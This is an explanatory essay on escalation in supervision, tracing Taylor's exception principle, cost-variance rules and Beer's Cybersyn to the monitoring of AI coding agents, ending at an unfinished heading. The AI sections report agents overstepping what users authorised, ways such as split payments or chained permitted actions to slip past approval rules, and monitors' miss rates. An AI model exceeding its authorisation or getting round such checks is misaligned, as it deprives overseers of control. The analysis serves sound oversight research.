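# Management by exception and escalation in the human supervision of AI

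## Taylor's exception principle and the decision to escalate

In management by exception, work proceeds by default and the supervisor deals only with cases that depart from a plan or standard. The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor described this approach for factories in 1903 and called it the exception principle. Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, later added signals that are passed up a hierarchy when nobody corrects a problem in time. Companies now use the same approach so that a few people can supervise many AI agents, which are AI systems that work on a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands or sending messages.

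The exception principle exists because a supervisor can read only so many cases in a day, and the work being supervised can produce far more. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) estimates that a single user might have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions daily. People who must approve every decision begin to approve by reflex. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) accordingly treats overseeing a fleet of agents as a matter of choosing which ones deserve scrutiny. The usual method is escalation, which means passing a case to a higher authority, here usually a person.

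In *Shop Management*, Taylor (1911, pp. 126–127) described the manager of a big firm "fairly swamped at his desk" by letters and reports. The manager thinks he should initial or stamp each one, and he believes that the mass of detail keeps him in close touch with the business. Taylor proposed that an assistant read the reports first and point out every departure from past averages or from the standards. The manager would then need only a few minutes to see how the works was doing, and Taylor wanted him to spend the time he saved on broad policy and on studying the character and fitness of the important men under him.

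Later versions often drop two details of this passage. First, Taylor's manager still receives short reports on every element of the business, with each current figure set beside an earlier one or a standard, so he can look at figures his assistant did not mark. Second, the assistant marks especially good results as well as especially bad ones. Cost accountants later took up the idea but have often looked only at overspending. But a job that takes much less time than the standard may mean that a worker has found a better method or that the standard is wrong, and a manager would want to know either.

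### The parts of an exception scheme

Any such scheme needs a standard, a measurement, a filter, a threshold and a recipient with authority to act.

The standard is the plan, average, limit or rule that someone uses to judge whether a case is normal or exceptional. Taylor put the standard before everything else. He wanted the same tools and methods throughout a plant, and he preferred uniformly second-class tools to a mixture of good and bad ones because, he said, men working with a mixture settle to the pace of the worst. Uniformity also helps the exception principle, since a manager can learn little from a slow job when every lathe has a different cutting steel.

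Taylor's shop measured work with time cards, which the workmen filled in themselves, and a cost sheet that set out each month's figures for comparison. The office would not enter a man's pay until his card was complete, which ensured that the cards came in. The level of detail in the measurements also matters. Koehler (1967) pointed out in *An Evaluation of Conventional and Statistical Methods of Accounting Variance Control* that in a summary report a bad week can cancel a good one, and one operation can offset another, so large departures disappear before anyone can flag them. Taylor's condensed reports carry that risk.

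The filter is whatever decides which cases to flag. Taylor used an assistant, but a statistical test, a fixed rule or an AI model can do the same job. The threshold is how large a departure must be before the filter flags it. Taylor gave no figure for this, only the word "especially". Wherever the threshold lies, the filter will make two kinds of error. It will flag some harmless cases (false alarms) and let through some that needed attention (misses).

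Koehler's example of a meat-cutter illustrates the trade-off between false alarms and missed faults. The standard time for butchering a cow is 245 minutes, and jobs with nothing wrong take from 220 to 270. If the foreman looks into every job shorter than 230 minutes or longer than 260, about 5% of these normal jobs raise a false alarm. Limits of 225 and 265 cut that to 1%. If a fault raises the average to 270 minutes, the foreman will miss it on a single job about 11% of the time with the narrower limits and about 27% with the wider ones. If the average rises only to 250 minutes, those figures are 89% and 97%, though a slip of that size also costs less.

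The recipient is the person the flagged case is sent to. Taylor, writing about reorganising a works, insisted that responsibility should always come with matching authority. The same applies here, because a flag changes nothing if the person who reads it cannot stop or correct the work.

Management by consent instead requires a person to approve each action before it happens. If the supervisor does nothing, work stops under consent but continues under exception. *Automation Management Strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that pilots strongly preferred consent, most often citing control as the reason. They moved towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. The survey recorded pilots' preferences and memories, so it cannot show which arrangement is safer. However, the conditions that moved pilots towards exception resemble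 those of a person supervising many agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) starts from the premise that nobody can approve each action in a long chain. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, which amounts to consent for a few kinds of action and exception for the rest.

Random inspection differs from both because it picks cases by chance, regardless of how they look. Most of the cases an inspector reads this way will be sound, which is wasteful, but the sample can reveal faults that the filter cannot detect. Taylor used a related method that he called the tickler, a file with a folder for each day of the year. It held reminders to inspect boilers, belts and the standards themselves at set intervals, whether or not anyone had reported trouble.

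### When a case is worth a reviewer's time

A threshold can be calculated instead of set by intuition. Let *p* be the probability that a case needs correction, *L* the loss that correcting it would avert, *c* the cost of reviewing it, and *r* the probability that the reviewer corrects it if it needs correction.

If the case goes through unread, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If a person reads it, the organisation pays *c* whatever happens, and it still bears the loss when the case was bad and the reviewer failed to correct it, which adds *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*. Review is therefore cheaper when

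*c* + *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L* < *p* × *L*,

and taking the common part from both sides leaves

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

The break-even value of *p* is *c* divided by *r* × *L*. Suppose a review costs $20 and a bad case costs $2,000. The threshold is 1% if the reviewer corrects every bad case (*r* = 1) and 2% if the reviewer corrects half of them (*r* = 0.5). A case with a 1.5% chance of being bad is therefore worth sending to the first reviewer, who averts an expected loss of $30, but not to the second, who averts only $15. Fewer cases are worth escalating when reviewers correct a smaller share of the bad ones.

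The size of the loss affects the threshold just as much. With a perfect reviewer and the same $20 review cost, the threshold falls to 0.1% when the loss is $20,000 and rises to 10% when the loss is $200. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) concludes that software that reads financial documents should not use a single confidence threshold for fields whose errors differ in cost. Its version of the rule accounts for the error rate that remains after review, regardless of the first reading. If that rate is 1%, a field with a $20 review cost and a $2,000 loss deserves review once its chance of error exceeds 2%.

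*Act or Escalate?* (2026) applies the rule to a language model agent, which estimates its chance of being right and hands the task to a person when the estimate falls below 1 minus the ratio of labour cost to error cost. In the $20 and $2,000 example, that threshold is 99%. The threshold can be much lower in content moderation. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) calculated the cost of review from the reviewers' time and hourly rate and set it at about 0.64 of the cost of a wrong decision. At that ratio, even with perfect reviewers, a decision is worth reviewing only if it has a better than 64% chance of being wrong.

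### The rule in cost accounting

The rule predates AI agents by half a century or more. A firm that uses standard costs sets an expected cost for materials, labour and overhead. The difference between the expected and actual cost is called a variance, and someone must decide which variances to investigate. Accountants commonly used 10% as the threshold. Others used control charts from factory quality control, which flag a result that is too far from the average given the ordinary spread of results. Duvall (1967), in *Rules for Investigating Cost Variances*, objected that the quality-control procedures do not explicitly weigh the cost of an investigation against the benefit of finding and correcting the cause.

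Harold Bierman, Lawrence Fouraker and Robert Jaedicke had already included those costs in a rule in 1961. According to Gribbin (1989), in *Analysis of the Distribution Properties of Cost Variances*, their rule is that a manager investigates a variance when *C* < (1 − *P*) × *L*, where *P* is the probability that the variance came from a process in good order. Since 1 − *P* is the probability that something needs correction, this is the rule above with *r* = 1.

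Koehler reproduces Bierman's example of a department that spends $13,000 against a yearly budget of $10,000. An investigation costs $40. If a fault exists and nobody finds it, the extra $3,000 will recur for four years, which at a 10% discount rate comes to about $9,000. The manager should therefore investigate unless the chance of a real fault is below about 0.4%.

Koehler argued that this example overstates the expected loss, because next year's review would probably catch a fault that this year's had missed. He put the chance of a fault lasting into a fourth year at about 3%. He also objected that the cost of investigating varies. A false alarm costs more to investigate than a real fault, because the investigator must check every possible cause before giving up, rather than stopping once the fault is found.

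His most serious objection concerns *P*. Bierman calculated 0.62 from the normal curve, but that number is the chance that an overspend caused by ordinary variation would be at least this large. The rule requires the chance that ordinary variation caused the overspend the manager has observed. Leo McMenimen, whose argument Koehler follows, imagined a company in which nothing ever goes wrong. The normal curve might give 0.3 for an overspend there, but the right answer is 1 because ordinary variation causes every overspend. Anyone who treats an anomaly score as a probability of harm risks the same mistake. McMenimen also let *r*, the chance of finding the cause, rise with the money the investigator spends.

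Later models were meant to improve the estimate of *P* by starting from a manager's prior experience of how often the process fails and updating it with each new figure. Kaplan (1975) surveyed the field in *Significance and Investigation of Cost Variances* and sorted the models by whether they use one observation or a series, and whether they count the costs and benefits of investigating. It is uncertain how much the refinement helps. In Koehler's test, on 1,000 hypothetical jobs, every statistical rule did better than the 10% mark. Magee (1976), in *A Simulation Analysis of Alternative Cost Variance Investigation Models*, compared seven rules. By Gribbin's account, the most elaborate practical one did best, but not much better than investigating anything more than two standard deviations above the standard. Both tests used invented data, but they suggest that most of the gain comes from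 knowing how much ordinary results vary.

The rule assumes that somebody knows *p*. Magee (1977), in *Cost Control with Imperfect Parameter Knowledge*, observed that users of these models seldom know the inputs, and proposed that a manager investigate partly to learn about the process. The formula *p* × *r* × *L* omits that benefit, so the rule tends to undervalue review of a process that nobody yet understands. For AI agents, *Act or Escalate?* proves that a steady bias in the agent's estimates raises expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. If an agent overestimates its own reliability by two percentage points and the threshold is 99%, it will keep acting alone until its true reliability drops below 97%. At that point, each unreviewed case carries an expected loss of $60 that a $20 review could have averted.

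It also assumes that a supervisor can judge cases one at a time. Magee (1977), in *The Usefulness of Commonality Information in Cost Control Decisions*, noted that variances in two processes may be correlated, so information about one can inform judgments about the other. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a coding agent that tried to read a script at the wrong path, although its earlier search had located the file. The agent later reported a setup step as missing after inspecting source code that contained it. It is unclear whether the failed read should have made a person check the later claim more closely. A rule applied to each action separately can account for the earlier error only if the estimate of *p* includes it.

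Escalated cases also share a reviewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose reliability declines as escalations accumulate, so *r* depends on how many other cases the filter has sent up. Lowering the threshold to reduce misses therefore makes the reviewer less reliable. If the extra load lowers *r* from 1 to 0.5 in the $20 example, the break-even chance doubles from 1% to 2%, and the cases between those two figures, which justified the lower threshold, are no longer worth the cost of reading.

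## Stafford Beer's algedonic signals and their trial in Chile

Stafford Beer had a different way to keep a supervisor's caseload small. He wanted a problem reported first to the people whose work had gone wrong, and to their superiors only if it persisted beyond a set time. He called the message to superiors an algedonic signal, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. Between 1971 and 1973 he tried to build such signals into Project Cybersyn, a computer system for Chile's nationalised industries. He described the design in a 1973 lecture, "Fanfare for Effective Freedom".

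By the end of 1971, Salvador Allende's socialist government had taken over more than 150 enterprises, including twelve of Chile's twenty largest companies, according to the historian Eden Medina's *Rethinking Algorithmic Regulation* (2015). The government had little experience running them. Fernando Flores, a young engineer at the state development agency in charge of the takeovers (CORFO), wrote to Beer for advice.

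### Nested units and variety

The design is based on Beer's Viable System Model, which describes any organisation able to survive on its own. In *Brain of the Firm*, Beer modelled it on the human nervous system. The algedonic signals depend on only part of the model.

The units in Beer's Viable System Model are nested. A plant belongs to an enterprise, the enterprise to an industrial sector and the sector to the national economy, and each has the same structure as the unit that contains it. Thomas (2006), in *Is the Viable System Model of Organization Inimical to the Concept of Human Freedom?*, compares them to Russian dolls. Each unit regulates itself, and the level above should intervene only as much as needed to hold the whole together.

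Beer measured the burden on a manager as variety. Raúl Espejo, who was Cybersyn's operations director, defines this in *Cybersyn, Big Data, Variety Engineering and Governance* (2022) as the number of possible states of a situation. Filtering reduces variety. A workshop with ten machines, each either running or stopped, has 2¹⁰ or 1,024 possible states, but a manager who hears only whether the workshop met its target has two states to tell apart.

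The workshop still has 1,024 states, and somebody has to deal with them. Beer relied on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law that only variety can control variety, meaning that a controller needs enough different responses to match the different things that can go wrong. In Beer's model, the workshop's own staff supply most of those responses, and the manager handles what they cannot. Filtering what reaches the manager is therefore safe only to the extent that the staff are competent to handle the rest.

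### From daily figures to a warning

Factory managers were to send a few figures to the government every day by telex, a machine for sending typed messages over a network. Medina lists raw materials, energy and the percentage of workers present, which served as a measure of worker satisfaction. Tonnes and attendance are hard to compare, so Beer converted the figures into ratios of three quantities. Actuality is what the plant achieves now. Capability is what it could achieve now with its existing resources and constraints. Potentiality is what it could achieve if the firm developed those resources and removed the constraints. From these come three indices:

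productivity = actuality ÷ capability

latency = capability ÷ potentiality

performance = actuality ÷ potentiality = productivity × latency

A hypothetical cement plant makes 800 tonnes a day, could make 1,000 with its present equipment and supplies, and could make 1,250 with a second kiln. Its productivity and latency are both 0.80, and its performance is 0.64. If poor maintenance scheduling cuts output to 700 tonnes, productivity falls to 0.70 and performance to 0.56. If a fuel shortage instead cuts capability to 875 tonnes and output to 700, performance is again 0.56, but productivity stays at 0.80 and latency falls to 0.70. The indices therefore distinguish a plant that is using its resources badly from one that has lost some of them, provided somebody keeps the capability figure up to date.

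A program called Cyberstride then examined each series of indices. Using a method that P. J. Harrison and C. F. Stevens had published in 1971, it assigned a probability to each of four explanations for the latest figure: no real change, a transient that will soon disappear, a change of slope that begins a steady rise or fall, or a step to a new level. Only the last two matter to a manager, because the first two need no action.

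The method is Bayesian. Like the later cost-variance models, it revises prior probabilities as figures arrive, so it estimates the chance that ordinary variation caused the observed figure, which Koehler found missing from Bierman's rule. The estimate still depends on sound prior probabilities.

Suppose the cement plant's productivity index falls from 0.80 to 0.70 overnight. For simplicity, assume that the cause is either a transient or a step, and that transients of this size are three times as common as steps. After one low figure, the probability of a step is 25%. The next day the index is 0.70 again. This is almost certain after a step, but the chance after a transient might be 1 in 50. The odds of a transient against a step therefore fall from 3:1 to 0.06:1, and the probability of a step rises to about 94%. Waiting for the second figure delays the report by a day, but it means the manager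 doesn't receive a report on every bad day.

### The escalation clock

When Cyberstride found a probable step or change of slope, it was to report this only to the responsible manager, and a clock would start at once. The time allowed depended on how quickly anyone could react and on how important the index was.

Suppose the cement plant has three days to correct a problem. The index falls on day 1, and the plant manager receives the report on day 2. If the index is back at 0.80 by day 4, nobody else hears of it. If it is still 0.70 on day 5, the computer centre informs the sector committee, the next level up in this example, and tells the plant manager that it has done so. The committee can then act. If it fails to correct the problem in its own allotted time, the level above it is informed.

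An algedonic signal differs from an ordinary exception report because it is sent only when the responsible level has left a deviation uncorrected for the time allowed. The sector committee thus learns both that output is down and that the plant manager has been unable or unwilling to restore it. This gives the committee a reason to step in that the low figure alone would not.

It also reduces how much work reaches the top. If 100 plants each have one lasting fault a month and their managers correct 90 of them in time, the committee hears of ten faults instead of 100. If it corrects eight of those, the next level hears of two. Taylor's assistant would have marked all 100 for the manager, including those that a foreman was already correcting.

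While the committee waits three days, the plant loses 300 tonnes of cement. That loss may be acceptable for the sake of leaving the plant manager in charge, but a gas leak would justify a delay of minutes at most, and irreversible damage would justify none. The system must also judge recovery by comparing the index with its old level, because a program that forecasts from recent figures will soon predict 0.70 and no longer treat it as unusual, although the plant has not recovered.

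Beer admitted that calibrating the system's sensitivity was a severe problem. The project's scale helps explain why. If 150 enterprises each reported ten indices a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 15 false alarms daily. A less sensitive setting would reduce that number but delay real warnings. The clock reduces the problem for higher levels, since a disturbance that passes by itself never reaches them, but plant managers would still receive all the false alarms.

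Beer also used "algedonic" in a second sense. For a plan called Project Cyberfolk, he proposed algedonic meters, which *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), Medina's history of Cybersyn, describes as a way for members of the public to show the government how satisfied they were. A citizen would turn a dial towards pleasure or pain without having to fit a complaint into a category that an official had already chosen. The meters used no standard or clock. They could therefore register a grievance that nobody had thought to ask about, but the government would have to find out what it was. The team built only a few prototypes.

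### What happened in Chile

The project began quickly. Chile's National Computer Corporation, ECOM, could spare time on only one mainframe, so Beer proposed to connect it to the factories by telex. The team found 400 unused telex machines in storage. Medina reports in *Project Cybersyn*, an article adapted from her book, that ECOM sent out the first results in mid-March 1972. They came from a temporary program that the consulting firm Arthur Andersen had written in London. The permanent version took longer, because engineers had to study every enterprise, choose its indicators and set the acceptable range for each.

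The factories' figures went by telex to CORFO and from there to ECOM for processing. Espejo recalls a delay of a few days, which the team called "almost real time". Drawing on Medina's book, the statistician Cosma Shalizi judges in notes also titled *Project Cybersyn* (2022) that the lag made Cyberstride a complete failure at its purpose of detecting problems before they became serious.

Both descriptions can be true. Beer wanted to replace long printed reports that the government compiled from monthly or yearly data. A delay of a few days is short compared with those reports but very long for an escalation clock. Suppose the computer centre needs three days to process each day's figures from the cement plant. The report that should have reached the manager on day 2 arrives on day 5. The manager fixes the fault at once, and on day 6 the index is back at 0.80. But when the three-day clock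 runs out on day 8, the newest figure the computer has processed is the 0.70 from day 5, so the sector committee receives an algedonic signal about a fault that the manager corrected within a day of receiving the report.

To avoid this, the allowance must cover the processing delay as well as the repair. A manager with three days to act would need a six-day clock, and the committee would hear of an unrepaired fault on day 11 instead of day 5. *Brain of the Firm* opens with a similar concern, that technology may change again before organisations have responded to the last change.

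Late reports also gave managers little reason to cooperate, because someone who had watched output fall for four days gained nothing from a telex reporting it. Shalizi thinks the delays made it harder to persuade busy managers to send their figures early and often, which would have delayed the reports further. Espejo and his colleague Isaquino Benadof had no authority to compel the managers. According to *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, industrial managers remained unconvinced that the system deserved their full compliance.

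The staff also departed from the rule that the responsible manager should hear first. Telexes in the project's archive show that when Cyberstride found an indicator outside its accepted range, someone at ECOM alerted the enterprise, the central telex room at CORFO and Espejo at the same time. This left the manager none of the time that Beer's design allowed for dealing with a problem before higher levels heard of it. The central staff may have held back and let the enterprise respond, but nothing in the arrangement required them to, so the enterprise's autonomy depended on their restraint. In Chile the only computer belonged to the centre. Shalizi points out that today each factory manager could run such a program locally. That would protect the manager's time to respond better than Cybersyn could, because the centre would not have the warning until somebody sent it.

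This weakness matters to the dispute over whether Beer had designed an instrument of control. The geographer John Adams, reviewing the 1973 lecture, called the model "a fully elaborated and computerized model of a tyranny". Werner Ulrich, another critic whom Thomas discusses, objected that Cybersyn could help workers produce more efficiently but did not help them choose what to work towards. Beer accepted that an algedonic signal limits a factory's freedom, but he thought the limit necessary because a factory that failed to act could endanger the whole economy. He also believed the right balance between local freedom and central control could in principle be calculated.

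Espejo had raised a difficulty with this by telex before Beer gave the lecture. He wrote that social phenomena go beyond the problem of control to "the problem of power", and warned that a cybernetics which ignored power might serve repression. Beer replied that he could not write his next book in one lecture. Thomas defends the project partly by arguing that Allende's government was not hostile to political freedom, but that defence depends on who was in office. By March 1973 Beer was receiving invitations from Brazil and South Africa, which both had repressive governments, to build comparable systems.

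The telex network was the part of Cybersyn that proved useful. In October 1972 truck owners began a national strike intended to halt the economy. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day during the strike, and the government used it to find trucks, fuel and open roads. Espejo recalled enterprises reporting that they were short of fuel, and command centre staff passing the message to others that could help. This was escalation of a kind, but the managers started it themselves and could say what they needed, which a productivity index does not show. Shalizi finds no sign that Cyberstride played any part.

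The military coup of 11 September 1973 ended the project. Medina notes that its makers had had little chance to check whether their statistical algorithms were correct. Chile's experience is therefore better evidence of how easily staff can drop the waiting period in such a system than of whether a well-calibrated waiting period, combined with prompt data, would have worked.

Writing fifty years later, Espejo says that critics have concentrated on the technology and missed Cybersyn's main contribution, which he considers to be the Viable System Model. He is not neutral, since he later founded a consultancy that applied the model, with Beer as its chairman. He and his students turned Cyberstride into a microcomputer program called Cyberfilter, and the consultancy worked on introducing it at companies such as Hoechst and 3M. These clients turned out to want help understanding their own organisations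 more than they wanted the program. In Uruguay, engineers used the same forecasting method to track indices for the president's office. Espejo admired the result but told the project's leader, Víctor Ganón, that without work on variety it had become an information system and could not balance power between the government and companies.

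## Escalation as a way to supervise many AI agents

Supervising many AI agents by escalation depends on four claims: that people cannot review every action, that most actions don't need human review, that a filter can pick out the ones that do, and that someone who sees only those few cases will judge them well and in time. There is plenty of evidence for the first claim, but hardly any published studies test how well people judge the escalated cases.

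Those who propose escalation for supervising AI agents seem not to mention Taylor, and only a few cite Beer. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, match one kind of escalation in companies' agent systems to Beer's algedonic channel, which they describe as a severity signal that bypasses the management hierarchy. In their description a case is escalated because it is serious, whereas Cybersyn was meant to escalate a case because the responsible manager had run out of time. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) adopts Beer's argument for local autonomy, but it is about how general AI might develop and has no procedure for calling in a person.

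Other proposals share only the structure. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) used the ranks of a hospital as the model for a system that checks medical AI, with agents in the roles of nurse, physician and specialist. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* calls for escalation policies that balance the cost of interrupting someone against the risk of letting the agent act, which is the expected-cost rule in words.

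Beer's term can also refer to signals that involve no human supervisor. In *Viable Systems* (2026), Tim Kellogg describes algedonic signals inside Strix, an agent he built. Strix records its successes in a file, and the software copies the last seven days of entries into the agent's memory. A second AI process checks each message Strix sends for habits Kellogg wants to discourage, such as idle questions that prolong a conversation, and sends Strix a note when it finds one. Kellogg wanted signals that did not always come from him, but he says he has found them difficult to develop. They may improve the agent's behaviour and so leave fewer cases to escalate, but Kellogg would not be alerted if Strix ignored every note.

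### Too many actions, most of them harmless

About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), which collected this and other figures from the companies' own disclosures. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform. That is one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. Staff read about 50 transcripts. Reading even 50 million a week, at ten minutes each, would take more than 200,000 people working full time.

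So nobody can read everything, but 50 isn't necessarily the right number. A larger team could read 500 or 5,000, and the expected-cost rule might well justify that.

The main argument for letting most agent actions proceed without human review is that they change nothing or can be undone. A coding agent, for example, spends much of its time reading and searching files, and developers can reverse many of its edits. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and that people review those that are irreversible, high-impact, external, novel or low-confidence.

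The claim is weaker for the decisions behind the actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve a plan as well as a single command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to run a command or take another single step. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, and a rejected plan was not necessarily dangerous. Still, a person may have a good deal to say about a plan even when they have nothing to add to the commands it produces.

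### Three sources of flags

A flag can come from the agent itself, from a fixed rule or from a separate model.

An agent that asks for help can use what it knows about the task, including doubts that its actions would not reveal. In the system that Kim and colleagues built, each agent rates the risk of a case and its own confidence, then recommends whether to pass the case up. Highly confident agents often requested a human clinician, mostly in cases that the system rated as high or critical risk, so the agents were responding to the stakes as well as to their own doubts. But both ratings come from the AI, so an agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy will rate deleting it as harmless and see no reason to ask.

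A fixed rule doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes applications in which a developer lists the actions that need review and the software pauses whenever an agent reaches one. But if a developer required approval for every payment above $1,000, an agent could still make ten payments of $900 without approval. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes more generally that a series of permitted actions can together bypass a control. Users also loosen rules that interrupt them. By June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

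A separate model can assess the ten payments together, but its errors are harder to predict than a rule's. It may miss the same problems as the agent, and if it reads the agent's reasons for an action, it may accept bad reasons. Where harmful actions are rare, even a fairly accurate model can raise more false alarms than correct ones.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode combines all three. Before Anthropic introduced it, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains the replacement.

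Auto mode immediately allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading files, and commands that the user's narrow rules permit. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them later through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model with instructions about what to block. Auto mode suspends any user rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, because such a rule would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

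The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage answers yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage examines the same material and reasons before it decides. Both stages receive only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the contents of files and web pages, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

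Anthropic tested this two-stage system on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The first stage alone raised false alarms on 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second stage reduced that to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

With only 52 cases, that 17% is about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. Anthropic also took the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the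 project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

Few users seem to do so. When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default on most individual and team plans, it reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not prove that users were careless. For better evidence, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%).

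The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed. That means 110 commands got past both. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier also blocked, but only about 5% of those it missed. A human check after this classifier would therefore have added little, at least with people working as these testers did.

The study tested management by consent rather than management by exception, because every tester saw a stream of ordinary prompts with one dangerous command among them. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that people would do better with fewer prompts. But even early on, before much fatigue had set in, they approved about five dangerous commands in six. The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose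 than a real user would. Anthropic also commissioned and published this study of its own product, so an independent replication would be useful.

Evidence from real use is consistent with this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is harder to interpret because users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

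### Counting blocks instead of days

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent first receives the reason, then looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. Manual approval resumes only after three consecutive blocks or twenty in total. If the agent is running without a user, the process ends instead.

Auto mode resembles Beer's escalation clock, with the agent in the plant manager's place, though Anthropic does not mention Beer. It counts blocks instead of time, which makes sense for a program that can try several commands in a minute. Waiting also does less harm, because the block has already prevented the action, whereas the cement plant keeps losing output until somebody repairs the fault.

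Some evidence supports treating repeated trouble as a warning. In an exploratory analysis of agent records, *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* found that statistical models predicted errors better when they took earlier errors into account. Those models give an error less weight as time passes. Auto mode's limit of twenty has no such decay, so a long session can reach it through false alarms alone. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, that would take about 5,000 harmless actions. Three consecutive false alarms are much less likely, unless the agent keeps retrying the same harmless command.

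A more serious difference is how each system determines that a problem is over. Beer's clock stops when the plant's measured index returns to its old level. Auto mode relies only on the classifier's next decision. If the classifier blocks an agent twice and then mistakenly allows a harmful command, the run of consecutive blocks ends and auto mode does not alert the user.

### OpenAI's internal monitor

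OpenAI's system for monitoring its own coding agents examines sessions after they end, so it cannot prevent an action but can consider everything that led to it. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports, from details OpenAI released in March, that a language model reads the whole session within 30 minutes of its completion. This includes the agent's internal reasoning, which auto mode's classifier does not receive. The model assigns a category and a severity level, and suspicious cases go to people.

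In five months the system covered tens of millions of coding trajectories, which are records of everything an agent did in a session. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety and security teams. Many of these alerts came from staff deliberately provoking misconduct to test the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare conduct such as coherent scheming.

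A thousand alerts in five months is about 46 a week, close to the 50 or so transcripts that people read each week at Anthropic. The similarity may be a coincidence. A small team can manage either number, but neither is evidence that only about 50 cases a week needed a person.

OpenAI also reported that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, along with others they had not. This is encouraging, but it does not establish the miss rate, because employees report only what they notice. Suppose agents misbehave in 200 sessions, conspicuously in 40 and quietly in 160. Employees report 20 of the conspicuous cases, while the monitor flags all 40 conspicuous cases and 40 of the quiet ones. The monitor has caught everything employees reported and 60 more cases, but it has missed 120. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure the miss rate on real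 traffic. Similarly, the absence of alerts at the highest level does not establish that no such cases occurred, because the monitor could have missed them.

### The people behind the filter

Researchers can estimate how many violations a filter misses by planting some and counting how many get through. Apollo Research, which produced *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, tested the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Pistillo and colleagues know of no comparable public test of the human reviewers who receive the flags. At Anthropic, flags go through automated filtering and AI-written summaries before people read any of the transcripts. The company has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate the summarising or the human review.

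There is indirect evidence that people can judge selected cases well. Users are willing to reject plans, which suggests that they do not approve everything automatically. Kim and colleagues found that feedback from clinicians raised their system's accuracy in medical triage from 40% to 60%. But the clinicians were experts judging cases in their own field, and someone who receives a summary of an unfamiliar agent's work may have much less basis for judging it.

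Good judgement can also come too late. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. A faster monitor could have saved at most 15 minutes, since nearly all the delay came after the review began.

A sudden rise in flags would lengthen the delay. At 50 cases a week, 5,000 flags would take almost two years to clear, although staff would presumably work faster in an emergency. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the organisation must slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. This limits how far the agents can get ahead of their reviewers, but sacrifices some of the speed that made the agents attractive.

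Many published designs leave such matters open. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, including 46 research papers. Seven described escalation clearly, 43 described it partially, ten were unclear and three showed that it was absent. By contrast, 40 clearly described how the agents used tools. One person did most of the coding, and the sample was not representative, though it favoured detailed technical documents. Some of the systems may also have escalation procedures that have not been published.

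Shi and DiFranzo argue that a handoff means little unless people know what triggers it, who receives it, what evidence that person gets and whether the agent stops in the meantime. Anthropic's account of auto mode covers most of these points. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total, the agent stops and the user is brought in. The account does not cover what the user sees of the earlier blocks, which they would need to tell a persistent agent from an overcautious classifier.

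## What people miss when they see only flagged cases

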